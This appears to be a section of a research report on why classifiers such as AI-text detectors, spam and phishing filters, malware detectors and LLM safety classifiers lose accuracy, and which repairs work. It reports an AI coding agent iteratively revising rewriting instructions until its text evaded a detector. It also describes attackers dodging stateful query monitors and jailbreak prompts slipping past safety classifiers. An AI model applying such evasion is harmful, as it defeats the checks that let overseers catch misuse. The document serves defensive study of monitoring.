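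In a simulation of deliberate evasion, an AI coding agent wrote instructions for rewriting AI text, checked which results a detector flagged, and revised the instructions until the text passed. Pangram caught 96.0% of ordinary AI-written abstracts but 27.0% of the rewritten ones. The researchers built another detector that adapts to each new batch of texts without authorship labels, and it caught 93.3% of the rewritten text.

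In later rounds, a conventional detector was retrained on the AI text from all earlier rounds. The agent needed more attempts to evade each new version, but it succeeded every time. By the final round, the conventional detector caught 49.2% of the AI text and the adaptive detector caught 99%.

The adaptive detector doesn't seem to have achieved this by flagging more human writing. The overall accuracies, 69.3% and 94.4% on equal numbers of human and AI texts, imply that both detectors wrongly flagged about 10% of the human sentences. That rate would be far too high for judging students, but the detectors based each classification on a single sentence.

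The contest shows how much accuracy a detector can recover if it sees the new texts before judging them. It doesn't show how quickly real users would lower a detector's accuracy, because the researchers counted rounds rather than days. An adaptive detector also depends on the AI texts in a batch resembling one another, and real users don't all follow the same rewriting instructions.

A new model can reduce a classifier's accuracy as much as deliberate evasion can. Ren and colleagues found that when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, Pangram classified only 34% of the model's abstracts as wholly or partly AI-written, although it was nearly perfect on older models. There is no suggestion that OpenAI designed GPT-5.4 to evade Pangram, so this counts as drift. Pangram did much better after an update in May, about two months after the release. But Pangram had reported catching 99.5% of GPT-5.4's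 text at the release. Ren and colleagues don't know why the results differ, but suggest that the length of the texts or their own prompt may be responsible.

Their test of human writing is the clearest example of a comparison in which writers had no incentive to satisfy an AI detector. They trained a conventional detector on human abstracts from 2010 and AI versions of them, then tested it on abstracts from each year to 2020. The share of human sentences that the detector recognised as human fell from 85.9% to 73.4%. The share for an adaptive detector barely changed, from 90.2% in 2010 to 89.8% in 2020.

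This drift creates false positives, so a study that counts only missed AI text would not detect it. It may also help explain why, in Karr and colleagues' study, Pangram flagged some of the recent original abstracts but none of the older ones. Pangram is probably less vulnerable than the small detectors that Ren and colleagues trained. Its estimate of AI use in recent abstracts was close to that of their adaptive detector, while the conventional detectors estimated an increase more than three times as large.

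The 12.5-point fall took ten years, whereas the coding agent needed only repeated access to a detector to find a way to evade it. That is good reason to think deliberate evasion can be much faster than drift in human writing, though not necessarily faster than the drift that follows a new model's release.

### When retraining changes the next batch

Retraining assumes that the next inputs will resemble the new data. If users respond to the retrained model, the inputs change again. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, in *Performative Prediction* (2020), worked out when repeated retraining converges.

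Suppose spammers hide a sales pitch among innocent words. The filter estimates the average number of innocent words in recent spam, θ, and ignores that many when it scores a message. Spammers use 20 innocent words if the filter ignores none, and add half a word for every word it ignores, so the next batch of spam contains 20 + 0.5θ innocent words on average. If the filter's operator retrains on each batch, the estimate rises from 0 to 20, then 30, then 35, and approaches 40.

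Suppose spammers respond more strongly and add 1.2 words for every word the filter ignores. They then make a bigger change after each retraining than after the one before.

| Retraining | Filter's estimate if spammers add 0.5 words | Filter's estimate if spammers add 1.2 words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 30 | 44 |
| 3 | 35 | 73 |
| 4 | 37.5 | 107 |
| 5 | 38.8 | 149 |

Three numbers determine whether Perdomo and colleagues can guarantee that retraining settles. The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move when the model changes:

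$$W_1\bigl(D(\theta), D(\theta')\bigr) \le \varepsilon \, \lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert$$

Here *D*(θ) is the data people produce in response to model θ, and *W*₁ is the average distance inputs must move to turn one set of data into the other. In the example, ε is 0.5 or 1.2.

The other two numbers are properties of the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. Smoothness, β, is the most the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change by one unit. Strong convexity, γ, is the minimum upward curvature of the loss, which ensures that each batch of data has a single best model. The spam filter's loss for a message with *z* innocent words is (θ − *z*)²/2. Its slope is θ − *z*, which changes by one whenever θ or *z* changes by one, so β and γ both equal 1.

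Repeated retraining is certain to settle if ε is below γ/β, and it approaches a stable model θ* at a predictable rate:

$$\lVert \theta_{t+1} - \theta^* \rVert \le \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma} \, \lVert \theta_t - \theta^* \rVert$$

With ε at 0.5, the gap between the estimate and 40 shrinks by half each time. With ε at 1.2, the condition fails and the estimate keeps growing. Real spammers would stop adding words once the additions spoiled the sales pitch. Failing the condition doesn't prove that retraining will go wrong, since the theorem only covers cases where the condition holds.

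A stable model can still be a poor one. Once the filter's estimate reaches 40, further retraining changes nothing, but the spammers are still adding 40 words to every message. Because the filter must also ignore innocent words in legitimate mail, it may block more of that mail. The theorem covers a smooth training loss, not the number of wrong decisions, which can jump when a score crosses a cut-off.

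Few operators know their ε, because measuring it would require deploying different models and seeing how much the inputs changed in response. Tests on old data can't measure it, because people don't respond to a classifier that hasn't been deployed. The malware benchmarks therefore measure how well retraining keeps up with changes that were happening anyway, and may make keeping up look easier than it is for a widely used product.

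Guarantees are weaker when users may arrive in an unfavourable order. If users don't alter their inputs, an operator with 1,024 candidate rules, one of them perfect, can follow the majority of the rules that haven't yet been wrong. It then makes at most ten mistakes, because each one eliminates at least half of the remaining rules. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) shows that this method can make a mistake every time if users respond to the current rule. If some user can choose among 500 altered versions of an input, no method without randomness can guarantee fewer than 499 mistakes. These are worst cases, but they show that fast updating isn't enough if the operator learns from altered inputs as though they were unaltered.

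### Who responds to whom

In Hardt and colleagues' game, the operator moves first and users respond. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) argues that this order depends on how often each side updates.

If a university updates its detector twice a year and students edit their essays every evening, the students can finish responding before the detector changes, so the operator leads, as in the original game. If a platform updates its filter every minute and spammers revise their messages once a week, the filter can adjust fully to each new message before the spammers react. The spammers then lead, choosing each message knowing that the filter will adapt to it. Zrnic and colleagues show that this reversal can benefit both the operator and the users.

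Ren and colleagues describe moving first as a disadvantage for detectors. It was an advantage for Hardt and colleagues' Jury because the Jury can predict how people will respond, whereas a conventional detector learns from texts that people wrote before they encountered the detector. An operator that can't predict how users will respond may do better to update quickly based on what they actually do.

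The same company can update its classifiers faster than some users adapt and more slowly than others do. Facebook's counters changed within milliseconds, faster than any phisher could rewrite a message, but its daily features updated too slowly for an attack that lasted a few hours. Chrome's old list took longer to update than the average malicious site stayed online, and Pangram needed about two months to catch up with GPT-5.4.

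The speeds below are measured from different starting points, so they can't be combined into a single rate. AISI's figures for hours to a jailbreak would be even harder to compare, because they measure how long an attacker takes to find one, not how quickly a classifier loses accuracy.

| What the clock or test measured | Result | Source | Live use or test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware missed by LightGBM, frozen after 2014 | 1.7% at the start, 50.5% in 2016–17, 64.1% in 2018–25 | Haque and colleagues | Test on real apps |
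| F1 of a malware classifier with monthly updates | 0.96 in 2014, 0.87 in 2016–17, 0.71 in 2018–25 | Kamol and colleagues | Test on real apps |
| Start of one phishing attack to detection | Eighth hour | Stein and colleagues, at Facebook | Live use |
| Refreshing the data that Facebook's classifiers use | 10–15 milliseconds, 5–10 seconds or up to a day | Stein and colleagues, at Facebook | Live use |
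| Life of the average malicious site | Less than 10 minutes | Google, quoted by Shteriova | Live use |
| Time between updates of Chrome's old list | 30–60 minutes | Shteriova | Live use |
| Registration of a malicious domain to detection | Median 16.3 days | *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* | Live use |
| First to last phishing email from one address | Average 41.5 hours, on one network in January 2021 | *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* | Live use |
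| Automated blocking rule to expert verification | Median 192.8 hours | *PhishLumos*, by its developers | Test on real phishing sites |
| Safe Browsing's detection of evasive pages after a report | From 35% to 73% in up to a week | *PhishLang* | Test of a live product |
| Release of GPT-5.4 to the Pangram update that improved detection | About two months | Ren and colleagues | Test of a live product |
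| Human sentences recognised by a detector trained on 2010 text | From 85.9% to 73.4% in ten years | Ren and colleagues | Test on old abstracts |

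## What keeps a classifier accurate, and who pays for it

Of the four assumptions behind the worry that users wear down a classifier's boundary, retraining addresses only the assumption that repair is slow or costly. An operator can also reduce the reward for crossing the boundary, make crossing it take more money or effort, or make it harder to find. All of these can restore accuracy on people who break the rules, but they often burden people who don't, or the staff who check decisions.

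### Removing the jump in the reward

An operator can reduce the reward for crossing a sharp cut-off by making decisions near it partly random.

Braverman and Garg, in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, give a small example in which half of the applicants are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1 to each applicant, and an unqualified applicant can give up 0.5 to look qualified. If the operator accepts everyone who looks qualified, all the unqualified applicants do this and get in, so half of the decisions are wrong. Accepting everyone or rejecting everyone also makes half of the decisions wrong.

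Now suppose the operator also accepts a random half of the applicants who look unqualified. Passing for qualified then raises an applicant's chance of acceptance from 0.5 to 1. That gain only equals the cost, so nobody has a reason to do it. The operator is now right about all of the qualified applicants and half of the others, so 75% of its decisions are correct.

The same idea works for the invented posts from earlier, where an author could lower a score at 20 cents a point to save a post worth €3. Suppose the chance of removal rises steadily from zero at a score of 72.5 to certainty at 87.5. Each point an author takes off then reduces the expected loss by 20 cents, which is what it costs, so nobody gains by editing. On average the filter removes 400 of the 1,000 rule-breaking posts, as it did before anyone edited, and about 19 acceptable ones, worth about €56 in total. Lowering the cut-off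 to 65 also removed 400 rule-breaking posts, but it cost people with acceptable posts €225.

The operator has to keep its promise to randomise, though. Once nobody edits, the scores are undistorted, and the operator is tempted to switch to a sharp cut-off because it would be more accurate. Braverman and Garg prove that, under their assumptions about costs, this temptation exists for every randomised rule that is more accurate than the best fixed one. The law may also rule out randomising by requiring the operator to treat identical applicants identically. Braverman and Garg suggest giving the operator noisier information instead, because it's easier to do without information than to ignore it. They proved their results only for a single feature and didn't test them on real users.

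Randomisation is also vulnerable to repeated uploads. If each upload has a 50% chance of removal, someone who uploads a post five times has a 97% chance of getting at least one copy through. To prevent this, the operator would have to decide once per post and recognise near-copies.

A graded penalty avoids this problem. The platform could show a post to one fifteenth fewer people for every point above 72.5, so that identical posts get identical treatment and uploading again gains nothing. But abusive posts in that range would keep part of their audience. Grading also doesn't stop people from adapting if the benefit of changing their score by a point outweighs the effort, as happened in the Kenyan experiment, where payments had no cut-off. And people may learn nothing from a penalty they aren't told about, as seems to have happened when Facebook hid comments.

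Both methods fail when editing is nearly free. If a rewriting tool cuts the cost from 20 cents a point to 2 cents, the chance of removal would have to rise over a range of 150 points to make editing not worth the cost, but the scale has only 100 points.

### Making an edit cost more

Operators can make the boundary harder to cross by relying on features that are hard to fake, as Facebook's phishing filters and the manipulation-resistant rule in Kenya did. Braverman and Garg show that if no change costs less than before, the best achievable result, after subtracting qualified people's effort, is at least as good. In the example with posts, doubling the cost to 40 cents a point would halve the range in which removal has to be random, and about 9 acceptable posts would be removed instead of 19.

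Features that are hard to change often describe the sender more than the message. A filter that penalizes new accounts or certain networks will slow down spammers, but it will also slow down honest newcomers, who can't make their accounts older either. The text of an essay has few features that are hard to change. A university could ask for drafts or question students about their work, which is harder to fake but takes teachers' time.

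Changing is also harder for some people than for others. Braverman and Garg construct a case with two equally qualified groups of different sizes, one of which finds it harder to change. If the operator publishes a single fixed cut-off to maximise overall accuracy, the cut-off will suit the larger group. The smaller group gets less accurate decisions whether changing is harder or easier for its members. Presumably its qualified members can't reach the cut-off in the first case, and its unqualified members reach it too easily in the second. In this example, adding the right amount of noise makes the decisions equally accurate for both groups.

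### Watching for people who test the boundary

People searching for a classifier's decision boundary tend to submit many near-copies of the same input, so an operator can make the search harder by detecting them. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes a system that stores recent queries and measures how close each new query is to the most similar stored ones. If they are too close, the operator can block the account. The researchers set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of their training data if those examples arrived in random order.

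At that rate, a service with a million harmless queries a day would flag 1,000 of them. The real number could be much higher, because ordinary users revise and resubmit. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which are harmless but nearly identical. A student who checks six drafts of her essay could also look like an attacker.

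Monitoring can work very well against people who don't expect it. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), defences such as Blacklight reduced the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%. But *Blacklight* (2020) found that the 2019 system caught only a small share of the queries in an attack, which left it vulnerable to a persistent attacker with several accounts. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes attackers who adapt to monitoring by making their queries just dissimilar enough to avoid detection. People can learn to evade the monitor because it is also a classifier with a cut-off.

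Another method flags accounts that send many queries close to the decision boundary. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* argues against it that an attacker who can send such queries is probably already close to success. The method would presumably also flag people whose acceptable posts often fall near the boundary, such as sex educators.

Much of this research concerns attacks that make small changes to images, so it's weak evidence about text, where two versions of a threat can share almost no words. Monitoring seems more promising against automated attacks such as AISI's, which triggered many flags. But it does nothing about people who practise on a stand-in model that the operator doesn't control.

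### Sending close cases to a person

Human review reduces the reward for getting just under an automatic cut-off, because the post then goes to a reviewer instead of straight to the public. Suppose the filter in the invented example removes every post that scores 80 or above, and people check every post that scores from 65 up to 80. If the reviewers make no mistakes, someone whose rule-breaking post scores 90 has no reason to edit it down to 75, but someone whose post already scores 75 edits it to just under 65 to avoid review. The filter removes 400 rule-breaking posts, and nobody with an acceptable post has to edit it or loses it.

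The queue now contains only the 150 acceptable posts that score between 65 and 80. An operator that judged its reviewers by how many violations they found would conclude they were useless. If it then closed the queue, removals would fall to 100.

Real reviewers make mistakes. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) say in *CoPE* that cognitive and emotional overload and the difficulty of coordinating thousands of people limit what reviewers can do. Two of them founded Zentropi, which develops automated moderation, so they have a reason to emphasise these problems.

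Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, provide more independent evidence from Bluesky, a social platform that combines automated labels with human moderators. They reviewed 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled and found that about 16% broke no rule. Of 1,000 unlabelled posts that closely resembled labelled ones, they found that 35% did break a rule. Some of these disagreements with Bluesky may come from different readings of its policy, because Bluesky doesn't publish its moderators' detailed rules. But many mistakes on borderline posts evidently remain despite human involvement.

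### Noticing a change in the scores

Retraining usually begins after someone notices a problem, and the correct labels that would reveal it may take days or weeks to arrive. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested a monitor that needs only the classifier's scores. It compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a stored set from harmless prompts and finds the largest gap between the shares of each set that fall below the same value. If 95% of the stored scores are below 0.2 but only 60% of the latest ones are, the largest gap is at least 35 percentage points. The monitor raises an alarm when the gap exceeds a limit calibrated on harmless traffic.

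Leong ran 800 tests with four safety classifiers. Each test began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 of a new kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or published jailbreaks. The monitor raised an alarm in every test, but in 106 of them it raised the alarm before the change or also raised one on a matching stream without a change. Leong counts the other 694 tests (86.8%) as valid detections.

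With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came an average of 39.7 prompts after the change. The alarm was slowest for Llama Guard, Meta's open safety classifier, on prompts in Singlish, a form of English spoken in Singapore. It took an average of 93.9 prompts across both window sizes. On unchanged streams, the false alarm rate ranged from 2% to 9.5%, depending on the classifier.

These delays would probably be longer in practice. The test streams switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so the monitor was detecting the arrival of harmful requests rather than a loss of accuracy, as Leong acknowledges. When new prompts arrived at a constant low rate, the monitor caught them 80% of the time only if they made up at least 20% of the traffic. A method that adds up small deviations detected a 4% share in a simulation, but needed about 930 prompts to do so. Leong's two tests of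 that method on varied harmless traffic gave contradictory results.

Deliberate evasion is even harder to detect this way, because a prompt that gets past the classifier has a low score and looks like harmless traffic. Leong tested 22 prompts that had got past one classifier, and the classifier's monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs. Comparing the classifier's scores with those of a second classifier worked better. With Llama Guard as the second, the comparison flagged 37 of 49 prompts that had got past the first.

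Varied harmless traffic also raised the false alarm rate, from 4.3% to 23.4% when the prompts included code and creative writing. The rate fell to 2.6% after Leong recalibrated the monitor on similar traffic. Leong recommends using alarms to choose what people review, not to enforce rules automatically.

### Recalibrating without new labels

After an alarm, Leong's system tries to adjust the classifier's decisions using conformal prediction. A conformal classifier gives a set of plausible labels, which may contain "safe", "unsafe", both or neither. If the set contains both labels or neither, the classifier abstains, and the operator could send the case to a person.

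The operator decides which labels are plausible by checking what probability the classifier gave to the correct label on examples with known labels. It then sets a limit that 90% of those probabilities reach. If the limit is 40%, a prompt with a 70% probability of being unsafe gets only the label "unsafe". A prompt with a 55% probability of being unsafe has a 45% probability of being safe, so it gets both labels and the classifier abstains.

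Coverage, the share of cases in which the set includes the correct label, should be about 90% as long as new prompts resemble the labelled examples. When they no longer do, conformal adaptation gives more weight to the labelled examples most like the new prompts and calculates a new limit, without needing new labels.

The adaptation worked reasonably well for one of the four classifiers, a small model called DeBERTa. Paraphrased requests reduced its coverage from 91% to 39.5%, and the adaptation raised it to 78.5%. For the other three, coverage never recovered by more than 10 points. The step that looks for similar examples separated old prompts from new ones perfectly, so it treated none of the old examples as similar and gave them all the same minimum weight.

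Leong largely fixed this for two of the three classifiers by compressing the data used to compare prompts. On published jailbreaks, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, Google's open classifier. Leong didn't measure recovery for other kinds of change. On prompts built to fool DeBERTa, the original method recovered only 2 points even for that classifier.

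Coverage can also be misleading, because a set that contains both labels always includes the correct one. A system could reach 100% coverage by abstaining every time. Leong didn't measure how often the classifiers abstained, so some of the recovered coverage might mean more work for reviewers.

### Changing the policy instead of the model

Conformal adaptation doesn't help when the rule itself changes. In *Case as Judge* (2026), a benchmark for moderation systems, policy revisions change the correct label of 10,000 posts, 20% of the total. A classifier that was perfect under the old policy would drop to 80% accuracy.

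Some newer classifiers read the written policy together with each post, so an operator can change their decisions by editing the policy, which could make repair much faster. In *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, Willner (2026) says that relabelling data for a conventional classifier took weeks or months. He reports building a policy-reading classifier in about an hour to block requests to undress or sexualise real people in photographs.

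Willner is describing a product of his own company, Zentropi. He says the classifier performed well on the real requests he used from the social platform X, but he hadn't tested it on a second dataset and expected somewhat lower accuracy there. He also says the people making these requests were hardly trying to disguise them, so the hour shows how quickly he could cover a new kind of abuse, not how quickly he could respond to people evading his classifier.

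The company's model has a smaller lead over its competitors on outside data. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained it on posts whose correct label depended on the accompanying policy, so it couldn't succeed by learning what hate speech usually looks like. On their own hate speech test, it had an F1 score of 0.91, compared with 0.74 and 0.80 for two classifiers with fixed categories. On an outside dataset, the scores were 0.84, 0.83 and 0.82. Its F1 score for harassment was 0.73. The researchers tested it only in English, and their training method needs policies that different people interpret in nearly the same way.

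Independent tests give mixed results. Majumdar and colleagues gave general-purpose models Bluesky's written policy and tested them on 1,000 random posts. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.5, had an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's system. Giving the models detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the share of posts they flagged and brought it closer to the researchers' judgements. Llama Guard had an F1 of only 0.14, and giving it the full policy didn't close the gap.

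Policies with many exceptions are much harder to apply. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify exactly which rules a chatbot conversation broke. The table compares GPT-5.5 with gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, an open model that operators can configure with their own policies.

| Kind of policy | GPT-5.5 | gpt-oss-safeguard | gpt-oss-safeguard, one rule at a time |
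|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 54.0% | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| With exceptions and conditions | 35.3% | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| The same, using invented concepts | 12.9% | 0.2% | 8.0% |

This is a strict test, because the average conversation broke about six rules and a model that found five of them failed, even though a platform would still have blocked the conversation. Checking one rule at a time helped the open model a great deal, but a policy with 29 rules then takes 29 checks. The difficulty with exceptions matters in practice because an operator that wants to stop flagging acceptable posts will often add an exception.

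Editing a classifier's policy doesn't always change its decisions. *LPG* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers deleted the rule that an unsafe example had broken, which made the example acceptable. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised policy-reading classifier, changed its decision to "safe" in only 36% of cases, so it might keep enforcing a rule after an operator removes it. A smaller general-purpose model changed its decision in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned before answering.

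Having a model read a policy for every post is also expensive. Based on figures from Majumdar and colleagues, Gemini cost up to about 1.2 cents per post. They collected 1.14 billion Bluesky posts over ten months, and checking all of them at that price would have cost about $14 million. The open model Gemma 4 did nearly as well, but it processed only about 49 posts a minute with the full policy, so keeping up with those posts would have taken around 50 copies running constantly.

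Writing the policy is also costly, according to *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The paper's system drafts policies from web searches, and in several fields the results were competitive with sections that experts had written.

These tests are decent evidence that operators can put a new rule into effect sooner. They don't show that editing a policy would restore accuracy against adaptive users, because none of them involved people who changed their posts in response to a revised policy.

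### Who pays when the catch rate recovers

Every repair in this table raises removals in the invented example from 100 back to 400, so an operator that tracks only the rule-breaking posts it removes can't tell who bears the burden of a repair.

| Repair | Acceptable posts removed | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the cut-off to 65, and everyone responds | 0 | Acceptable authors spend €225 on edits |
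| Lower the cut-off to 65, and acceptable authors don't notice | 150 | None |
| Raise the chance of removal gradually | About 19 | Identical posts get different outcomes |
| Review everything from 65 up to 80 | 0 | 150 reviews, and 150 acceptable authors may have to wait |

The Bluesky results show a similar problem with real posts. Majumdar and colleagues judged that 27 of the 1,000 random posts broke the rules. Their figures imply that Bluesky's system caught about three of these and flagged no acceptable posts. Gemini caught about 18 but also flagged about 15 acceptable posts. Replacing Bluesky's system with Gemini would reduce missed violations in the sample from 24 to nine and nearly triple F1, but it would flag about 15,000 acceptable posts in every million posts. These numbers are rough because the sample contained so few violations.

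The people whose posts are wrongly flagged may also be missing from the test data. None of the models flagged any of 1,000 posts from verified organisations such as news media, universities and government bodies. An operator that tested only on posts like these would have found no false positives, because institutions tend to write conventionally.

People whose writing is unusual are more exposed to false alarms. DeBERTa classified 62% of the creative-writing prompts in Leong's supposedly harmless traffic as unsafe. Leong removed those prompts before measuring the monitor's false alarms, so the 23.4% figure excludes them. Zhang and colleagues found that when a chatbot denied a statement or attributed it to someone else, GPT-5.5 sometimes treated the statement as the chatbot's own. A classifier that made the same mistake on a social platform could flag people who quote an insult to condemn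 it.

Appeals can correct some of these decisions, but they take both the author's and the reviewer's time, and an author whose post was quietly demoted may not know there is anything to appeal. Operators could find more of the losses by checking random samples of the posts they remove or demote and recording the kinds of writing in them. The samples still wouldn't include acceptable posts that people reworded to avoid the filter or decided not to publish.
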